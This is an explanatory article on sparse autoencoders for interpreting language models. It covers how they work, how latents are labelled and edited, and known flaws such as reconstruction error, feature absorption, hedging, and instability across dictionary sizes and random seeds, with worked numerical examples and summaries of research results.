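# When known flaws in sparse autoencoders matter and when they do not

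## How a sparse autoencoder works and what people ask of it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model. Each signal is a long list of numbers, which the SAE rewrites as a sum of a few patterns from the very large set it has learned. People interpret the patterns, give them labels such as "Arabic script" or "legal language", and strengthen or suppress them to see how the larger model's behaviour changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it. SAEs have several well-documented flaws, and researchers disagree about how serious they are.

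### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called its activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small models, whose activations have 512 entries in one and 1,024 in the other. Later layers receive only these vectors, so any information they use about the text must be in the vectors in some form.

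In some layers, each entry of an activation is the output of one artificial neuron. A few neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Inception v1, an older image classifier, has a neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. When a polysemantic neuron fires, an observer reading the activation entry by entry cannot tell which of its triggers was present.

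### Features as directions, and more features than dimensions

SAEs rest on two assumptions about how models store information. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature, meaning a property that the model itself represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation h is then a weighted sum,

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where wⱼ is the direction of feature j and fⱼ is the strength with which it is present. Word vectors supply the classic illustration: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen".

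*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as days of the week represented on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and support for it in one model is little evidence that it holds in another. The results also depend a good deal on which features researchers look for. Neel Nanda and others trained linear classifiers on the activations of a model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. The classifiers distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy. Much SAE research takes the hypothesis as a working assumption.

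The other assumption is superposition, which means that a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

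This packing causes interference, where a measurement along one direction also picks up features that lie along neighbouring directions, so superposition works only while few features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with three directions in a plane, at 120° to one another. If only one feature is present, with strength t, measurements along the other two directions give −t/2. The ReLU removes these negative values, which leaves all three strengths exactly correct. If all three features are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if no features were present.

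Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k of m features are present at a time, and a linear measurement has to recover each of them approximately, then on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough. Because m enters only through its logarithm, a layer can hold exponentially many features. They also distinguish the direction that represents a feature from the direction that reads it. A reading direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the representing directions of the other features, but the representing directions may overlap heavily with one another.

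Superposition remains a hypothesis for real language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that a model could store its features in perpendicular directions that are not aligned with the neurons, and every neuron would look polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, with a single neuron and four kinds of context, each followed by a different token. The model's average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one kind of context and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

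### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long vector z, whose entries are the latents:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

Each row of W measures the activation along one direction, and the offset c sets how strong the measurement must be before the latent fires. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

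Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, b is a constant offset, and the full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared error encourages accurate reconstruction, and the penalty, weighted by λ, encourages using few latents. Shrinking a latent's value and lengthening its decoder direction by the same factor would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, training keeps every decoder direction at length one.

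There are three common ways to enforce sparsity. The L1 design described above penalizes the total value of the latents. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Researchers compare the sparsity of different SAEs using L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

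Stronger mathematical methods for finding sparse sums exist, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the one-step encoder, partly because it can process billions of activations and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the language model, which consists of similarly simple steps, cannot itself access. Their loss contains no term for human concepts or for what the language model does next. Latents often match a concept, but this is an empirical finding that has to be checked for each latent.

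### A worked example

Take an activation with two entries, h = (2, 1), and a dictionary of three directions at 120° to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the encoder measures along these same directions and all offsets are zero. The measurements are 2 for the first latent, −1 + 0.87 = −0.13 for the second and −1 − 0.87 = −1.87 for the third. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so z = (2, 0, 0) and only the first latent is active. The reconstruction is 2d₁ = (2, 0), and the remainder, or reconstruction error, is (0, 1).

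The decoder could rebuild (2, 1) exactly with latent 1 at 2.58 and latent 2 at 1.15. This would reduce the squared error from 1 to 0 but raise the sum of the latents from 2 to 3.73. For any λ above about 0.58, the one-latent answer therefore has the lower loss, despite its larger error.

The sparsity penalty also distorts the latents that stay active. If λ is 1 and only latent 1 is active, the loss is 1 + 2 = 3 when the latent's value is 2, but 1.25 + 1.5 = 2.75 when its value is 1.5. Training thus pushes the latent below the value that best fits the activation. This bias is called shrinkage. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues set out to remove it by having one part of the encoder determine which latents fire and another estimate how strongly.

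### How latents get labels

A trained SAE yields thousands or millions of latents without names, far too many for people to inspect. To label them, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure that OpenAI researchers had introduced for neurons. GPT-4 reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of what they share. A language model then receives only the description and predicts how strongly the latent fires on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

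The scores vary widely. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, a label about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no label. On average, the latents scored well above neurons, random directions and standard statistical decompositions in the early layers, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer.

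A label based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly may not fit its weaker activations. For a latent that Bricken and colleagues labelled "Arabic script", 98% of the tokens were Arabic script when its value was above 5, but only 25% were when it was barely active. People and language models are also good at finding a theme in any small set of texts. Shi and colleagues recall an experiment by Tolga Bolukbasi and others in which the top examples for random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. A label based on top examples also describes which texts activate a latent, not how the latent affects the model's output.

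### Reading, editing and replacing

Everything people do with an SAE uses one or more of three operations. *Reading* a latent means running the encoder and looking at the latent's value, without changing the language model's computation. In the worked example, a reader who has labelled latent 1 "French text" sees that its value is 2 and concludes that the text is French. This conclusion depends on the encoder and the label, so the missing (0, 1) matters only if it contains the information the reader wanted.

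*Editing* a latent means changing its value and passing the difference on to the model. If z′ holds the new values and D is the matrix of decoder directions, the edited activation is

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Switching latent 1 off in the example gives (2, 1) − 2(1, 0) = (0, 1), which leaves the remainder unchanged. The result depends on the decoder direction, because that is what the edit adds or subtracts. Cunningham and colleagues used edits of this form on sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which a model should complete with "Bob". They gave latents the values those latents had taken on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and this moved the model's predictions towards "Vanessa". They needed fewer changes than with principal components, the standard statistical way of breaking vectors into parts.

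*Replacing* the activation means the model continues from the reconstruction ĥ. In the example, it would receive (2, 0), without the remainder. Researchers do this to explain the model in terms of latents alone, and also to test SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure an SAE's quality partly by how much worse the model predicts text after the replacement.

Experimenters can combine these operations without noticing. If someone switches latent 1 off and also sends on the decoder's output, the model receives (0, 0), and any change in its behaviour reflects both the edit and the lost remainder. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend keeping the remainder when editing a latent. Even then, the edit can push the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce.

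### Six guarantees

Anyone who relies on one of these operations needs some guarantee about the SAE, and six guarantees cover most cases. The examples in the table use a hypothetical latent labeled "legal advice".

| Guarantee | What it promises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | When the latent fires, the concept is present | Of 100 firings, 95 fall on legal advice |
| Recall | When the concept is present, the latent fires | It also fires on legal advice in slang or in Spanish |
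| Coverage | The relevant features have matching latents at all | If the model represents tax law and contract law separately, the dictionary has a latent for each |
| Causal effect | Editing the latent changes behaviour as its label predicts | With the latent off, the model stops giving legal advice |
| Faithfulness | The latents and links in an explanation are those the unedited model uses | The model's refusal really runs through this latent and not by another route |
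| Stability | The conclusion survives retraining the SAE or changing its size, sparsity or data | A second SAE, trained afresh, leads to the same finding |

The Arabic latent provides an example of evidence for some of these. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires (its precision). Its recall is imperfect. In a random sample, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", and another latent fired in exactly those places. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, so the label also held up as a causal claim. They then trained a second language model from a different random start, with its own SAE, and found a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the original's, which is some evidence of stability.

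These are favourable numbers. Bricken and colleagues say they chose this latent because a computer can easily check which script a text uses, and most concepts are harder to check. Testing one latent, however thoroughly, also cannot measure coverage, which concerns the features that have no latent.

In practice, one guarantee can hold while another fails. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires only on apostrophes but misses many of them, because other latents handle the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't", so it has excellent precision but poor recall. Causal effect likewise does not guarantee faithfulness. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Aleksandar Makelov and others in which an edit changed a model's answer as intended, but did so by activating a pathway that had been dormant before the intervention. The edit was therefore wrong as an explanation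 of the unedited model. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activation. At the highest, an account in terms of features predicts how the model's internal values and behaviour would change in hypothetical cases that were not used to fit the account. They too warn that one level does not always imply the next.

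### When a flaw matters

Sparse coding, the mathematics behind SAEs, dates from the 1990s, and its use on language models took off in 2023 with the papers by Cunningham and Bricken and their colleagues. Anthropic, the company behind the second paper, wrote in a public summary, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, that it expected the next main obstacle to be engineering rather than science. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial system, with a dictionary of 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever fired. Leo Gao and others trained 16 million latents on GPT-4. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 trained SAEs covering every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and parts of a larger one. Its makers cautioned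 that many latents probably overlap, so 30 million latents would not mean 30 million features.

The results since then have been mixed. In large comparisons, SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting and steering concepts, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority. Other groups reported successes. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these results are compatible because the failures come from tasks where the concept is known in advance and the successes from tasks where the aim is to discover unknown concepts.

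Their distinction is one instance of a more general test, which is that a flaw matters to a use only if it breaks a guarantee the use depends on. The Arabic latent that does not fire on "al-" is inadequate for a monitor that has to flag every Arabic token. But a researcher who asks whether the model represents Arabic script at all needs only one latent that is right when it fires, so the missed tokens do not matter. Reconstruction error also matters for some uses and not others. It can leave the interpretation of a good latent unaffected, but when someone replaces the activation with its reconstruction, the error enters the model's next computation.

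## Reconstruction error: what the SAE leaves out

An SAE almost never rebuilds an activation exactly. In the notation used earlier, the reconstruction error is

e = h − (b + Dz)

where b + Dz is the SAE's output. In the worked example, it was (0, 1). The direction of the error determines which information the SAE has lost, but the usual scores measure only its length.

### Explained variance

The most common score is explained variance, which compares the squared length of the error with how much activations vary around their mean h̄:

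explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖e‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs the mean scores zero.

An SAE can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still miss a feature completely. Suppose a feature appears on one token in a thousand, with strength 3, at right angles to the rest of the activation, which has a variance of 100. The feature adds about 0.001 × 3² = 0.009 to the variance. An SAE that drops it and rebuilds the rest perfectly explains 100/100.009 of the variance, or 99.99%. Training does little to correct the omission, because the dictionary has a limited number of latents and other features reduce the loss more. For example, a feature with strength 1 on 2% of tokens adds about 0.02 to the variance, more than twice as much. The rare feature might matter far more to a safety researcher, but the loss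 doesn't measure that kind of importance.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on artificial data with known features explained 71% of the variance but recovered almost no features other than the most frequent ones. Longer training may not recover the others. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition under which a missing feature can remain in the error even after training has settled. The feature's direction must not be too similar to that of an existing latent, but the more the feature varies while that latent is inactive, the more similar the two directions can be.

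A few enormous values can inflate the score further. Many language models produce such values, known as massive activations, at a few token positions, where they attract attention from other tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so the score can be high even when they reconstruct the rest poorly. If the direction holds 99% of the variance and an SAE leaves 0.2% of the total unexplained, nearly all of that error is in the remaining 1%, so the SAE has missed about a fifth of it. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction.

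Their SAEs were small, with dictionaries only four times as wide as the activations, and most public dictionaries they checked do better. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the unexplained share hardly changes when the dominant direction is left out, partly because some developers rescale activations before training. For Gemma Scope 2, that share roughly doubles.

Variance is also an imperfect guide to what drives behaviour, because a small share of it can account for much of the effect on a model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wes Gurnee and others split each concept's vector into a part that strongly affects the output and a remainder. The influential part held 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the same part of another concept's vector put that other concept in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5%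 for swapping the remainder. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. It also did not test whether SAEs lose the influential part.

### What replacement costs the model

Replacing the activation with its reconstruction is a more direct test. Researchers often report the result as loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

Here L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss with the activation set to zero. Zeroing a whole layer's activation makes the model's predictions so much worse that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. If L is 2.0, L_SAE is 2.2 and L_zero is 12.0, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss.

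Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore proposed measuring instead how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss. Their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Mapping all of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents, according to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*.

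That SAE dates from 2024, and newer training methods reduce the damage to the model. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output, which reduced the damage by up to 44% at the same sparsity. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) adds a short final phase that trains the SAE to preserve the model's predictions.

The drop in performance also depends on which tokens' activations the experimenter replaces and on how well the text matches the SAE's training data. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports tests on a model that answers questions about images. Replacing the activations of only the image tokens lowered accuracy slightly. Replacing the activations of all tokens reduced accuracy almost to chance, and the model stopped giving coherent answers, probably because the SAEs were trained mainly on image captions, whereas the test used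 complex multiple-choice questions.

Writing SAE reconstructions back into a model usually raises the loss, but one recent result seems to be an exception. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on activations from several layers of a small Llama model, choosing for each token the layer that mattered most for predicting the next one. With 64 active latents, its reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20, whereas those of an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. They attribute the decrease to the SAE removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. However, the procedure uses the correct next token to choose the layer, so the choice may carry information about the answer. The lower loss also doesn't show that the reconstructions are accurate, since a perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged.

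### Whether the error is worse than noise

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than the random points did, which suggested that SAEs systematically lose information the model uses.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced this result but argued that the random points were a poor comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, whereas Gurnee's noise was equally likely to point in any direction. Lee and Heimersheim instead drew two random points from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and moved the activation along the difference between them. In the middle of the network, this noise did about as much damage as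 SAE error of the same length, though the match was closer in some layers than in others.

SAE error therefore no longer looks unusually harmful, but it still does as much damage as noise that resembles the model's own variation. The damage also depends on more than the error's length. SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions have longer errors than ordinary SAEs, but those errors disturb the predictions less.

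### How much of the error is predictable

Researchers sometimes call the error the "dark matter" of SAEs. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it has any structure by fitting a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation:

e ≈ Bh

If an SAE has no latent for some direction, it always leaves out the part of h along that direction, so multiplying h by a fixed matrix predicts the omission exactly. No fixed matrix can do this when a latent activates for its feature in some contexts but not in others.

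Across SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the matrix explained between 15 and 72% of the variance in the error. Predictions of the error's squared length explained 70 to 95% of the variance in that length. If shrinkage of the latents accounted for this, the predicted error would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activation, but it did not.

In the middle layers, larger dictionaries left less linearly predictable error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. This is modest evidence that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

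It is unclear how far larger dictionaries can reduce the error. Shi and colleagues quote a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where n is the number of latents:

unexplained fraction = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

By this formula, 16,000 latents leave 31% of the variance unexplained, a million leave 22%, and the unexplained share never falls below 18.6%, however large the dictionary. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their results for GPT-4. Shi and colleagues caution that such a constant comes from extending a curve beyond the measured sizes, so it does not prove that every method would have the same limit.

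More recent work traces some of the error to avoidable causes. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs, and that error had less linear structure. The general-purpose SAEs had evidently missed features of clinical text that an SAE can learn. Delisle and Tan found another cause in tokens with massive activations, where SAEs in three models used about 63 of their 64 active latents to help reconstruct the dominant direction. Handling that direction separately reduced the remaining error by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models, so most of the error has other causes.

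### Editing a latent while keeping the error

An experimenter who edits a latent can avoid most of this damage. By the definition of the error, every activation satisfies

h = b + Dz + e

Changing the latents from z to z′ while leaving b and e alone gives

h′ = b + Dz′ + e

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels b and e and leaves the edit introduced earlier:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

If z′ equals z, the model receives its original activation and behaves exactly as before, no matter how poor the SAE is. Without the error term, the activation would change by −e even when z′ equals z.

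The worked example shows how dropping the error can exaggerate a latent's effect. Suppose a score that the model computes later, such as its preference for one answer, equals 0.1 times the first entry of the activation plus the second entry. Switching latent 1 off while keeping the error changes the activation from (2, 1) to (0, 1) and lowers the score by 0.2. Switching it off and dropping the error changes the activation to (0, 0) and lowers the score by 1.2. An experimenter who compared this last score with the unedited model's would credit the latent with six times its real effect.

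Keeping the reconstruction error has become a common precaution. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) compute the error first, set the chosen latent to a fixed value, decode, and add the error back before the model continues. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) also keeps the error in its intervention experiments, so that the edit does not degrade the model.

The edited activation may still be one that the model would never produce, because it combines new latent values with the original activation's error. Engels and colleagues' results show that the error depends on the activation, so if the model had arrived at the new latent values by itself, the error would usually have been different too. In the worked example, running the encoder on the edited activation (0, 1) does not recover the intended latent values. It gives latent 2 a value of 0.87, although the edit left that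 latent at zero.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested how the model responds to unnatural combinations of latents. They took the latents active on a real token, swapped each for another that fires about equally often, and decoded the result. They then pushed real and artificial activations step by step towards random points and measured how much the last layer changed. Small pushes to real activations had little effect, as if the model were correcting for noise. Artificial activations could not be pushed as far before the last layer changed substantially, even when the replacement latents had realistic angles between them, and reconstruction error explained little of the difference. These experiments swapped every active latent at once, so editing a single latent may produce a less unnatural activation.

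Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend four controls for such experiments, which are making an empty edit, comparing the result with other edits of the same size, using values that the latent takes on real text, and checking whether unrelated behaviour changes.

These controls are still necessary when reconstruction error is low. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one point in Gemma 3 1B on three simple language tasks. Unexplained variance was almost uncorrelated with errors in predicting the direction of the latents' joint effect from their separate effects.

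### How the harm depends on the operation

Reconstruction error matters most when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's original activations, because an account based on reconstructions alone describes a weaker model than the one people use. Researchers who trace computations through latents therefore usually include the error as a separate, unexplained node.

Reconstruction error is an equal problem for claims that something is absent, even when nobody changes the activation. If no latent for deception fires, the model may still represent deception in the part that the SAE missed. This is realistic, since Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on the error and found interpretable latents there. Evidence of absence has to come from searching the original activations, because a linear probe trained on reconstructions would also miss what the SAE left out.

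Edits that keep the error are safer, but they may not fully remove a concept. Switching off every latent for the concept leaves the error unchanged, so later layers can still use any trace of the concept it contains.

Reconstruction error is often harmless when a researcher uses a latent only as a lead and tests it without the SAE. Suppose a latent suggests that a model treats messages from children differently, and a researcher confirms this by changing only the stated age in a prompt. The evidence comes from the unedited model, so it does not depend on how well the SAE reconstructs activations. The error can still cause the researcher to miss other leads, which matters if they want a complete list.

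## Splitting, absorption and dictionaries that disagree

Even an SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly can have misleading latents. Many combinations of latents can rebuild the same activation, and training favours the sparsest, which often does not match the model's own features. The learned latents also depend on the dictionary's size, the chosen L0 and the random initialisation.

### How sparsity merges features

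Suppose a model has a feature p for "starts with S" and a feature c for the word "short". Their directions are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1. Since "short" starts with S, c never occurs without p, so the activation on "short" is p + c. The two features form a hierarchy, with p as the parent and c as the child.

An SAE could give each feature its own latent. On "short", both latents would fire with value 1, so the sparsity penalty would count 1 + 1 = 2. Alternatively, the second latent's decoder direction could merge the two features:

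d₂ = (p + c)/√2

This direction has length one, as training requires, and a value of √2 reconstructs p + c exactly. The penalty then applies to a total of only √2, about 1.41. Both versions have zero reconstruction error, so the merged one always has the lower loss.

Merging works only if the first latent is inactive on "short", because otherwise the output would contain p twice. The encoder can ensure this by measuring along p − c instead of p. On other words that start with S, the measurement is still (p − c)·p = 1. On "short", it is (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0. The result is feature absorption, where the latent looks like a detector for "starts with S" but has a hidden exception for "short".

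Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the flaw and proved that every small step towards it lowers the loss. Let δ be the amount of the parent that the child's latent has taken over, from 0 to 1. With decoder directions of length one, the two latents' values on "short" add up to

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 to √2. In a TopK SAE, merging frees one of the k active latents for other uses, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a design of this type too.

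Feature splitting follows from the same arithmetic. If the dictionary has a separate latent for every word that starts with S, a general latent for words starting with S never has to fire, and the concept is represented only as a component of many narrow decoder directions. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. Splitting can also be mild. One Gemma Scope SAE has a latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. A researcher can easily find both, and for some questions two latents are more useful than one.

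Sparsity can merge even unrelated features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a model that represents three colours and three shapes. With six latents, one for each colour and each shape, an SAE can describe any coloured shape using two active latents. With nine, one for each combination, it needs only one active latent, so a large SAE may learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

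### The first-letter experiments

Spelling is a convenient test for absorption because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, as in "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the activation at the new word and trained a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on labelled activations) for each letter. For each probe, they found the SAE latent with the most similar encoder direction. They compared the two on words not used to train the probes, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

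No SAE did as well as the probes. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision but low recall, and latents from SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse.

One SAE for layer 3 shows how absorption lowers recall. Its main latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81 out of 1. However, it did not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word, and a latent for "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction contained only about a fifth as much of the probe's direction as the main latent's did, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off weakened the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than switching off any other latent. Once the probe's direction was removed from the "short" latent, switching it off no longer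 had a significant effect.

To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent pointed partly in the probe's direction and affected the answer much more than the rest. The absorption rate is the share of words correctly classified by the probe that were absorbed. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues later used the same method to measure a rate of 0.49 in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

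This method probably undercounts absorption, because it does not count words on which several latents take over from the main one together or the main latent fires weakly. Weak firing is likely when a feature's strength varies. In one experiment with artificial data, the parent's latent activated at 1.00 when the parent occurred alone but only 0.22 when the child was also present. When the parent was slightly weaker, at 0.75, its latent did not fire.

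First letters may be unusually prone to absorption, because every word in the vocabulary falls under some letter. We therefore cannot infer from the rates how often absorption affects a concept such as deception, for which nobody has a complete list of cases.

### Too few latents, or too few active at once

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes another flaw, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When an SAE has a latent for one feature but none for a second, correlated feature, it mixes some of the second feature into the first one's latent because this lowers the reconstruction error.

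For example, suppose an SAE has a single latent, and p occurs alone on 30% of tokens and with c on another 10%. If the latent points along p, the average squared error is 0.10. The best direction is tilted about 17° towards c and lowers the error to 0.07. Here the reconstruction term causes the flaw, which distorts both the encoder and the decoder.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of the features that the new ones learned, the old latents should have lost those parts, and they did at every dictionary size tested. The effect was strongest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still measurable at 65,536.

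Setting L0 too low has a similar effect. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of other features, including negative amounts of features that rarely occur with its main feature. In a language model, for example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of "Harry Potter". With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

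The faulty SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Developers commonly choose between dictionaries by reconstruction error, which here would lead them to pick the faulty SAE.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much an SAE's decoder directions overlap, because in their artificial data the overlap was smallest at the correct L0. Their estimate for Gemma 2 2B matched the L0 at which SAEs detected concepts best, and it implies that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

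### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the basic units of a model's representations. Leask and colleagues call such units canonical if they form a unique, complete set and do not break down into smaller ones. They tested SAEs against this standard in two ways.

The first was to stitch together SAEs of different sizes. They took an SAE for GPT-2 small with 1,536 latents and inserted its latents, one at a time, into an SAE with 768. Some latents lowered the reconstruction error, which means they added information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others raised it, because the combined SAE counted the same information twice. The useful additions were mostly latents whose decoder directions had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. There were 657 of these, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was therefore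 incomplete as well as coarser.

For the second test, they trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 latents. The direction for "Einstein", for instance, broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Large dictionaries thus contain many latents that are combinations of simpler ones.

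The stitching result is stronger than the meta-SAE result. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its breakdowns are approximate. A model might also use "Einstein" as a single unit even though its direction is close to a sum of other directions.

### Dictionaries from different random starts

Two SAEs of the same size can also disagree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

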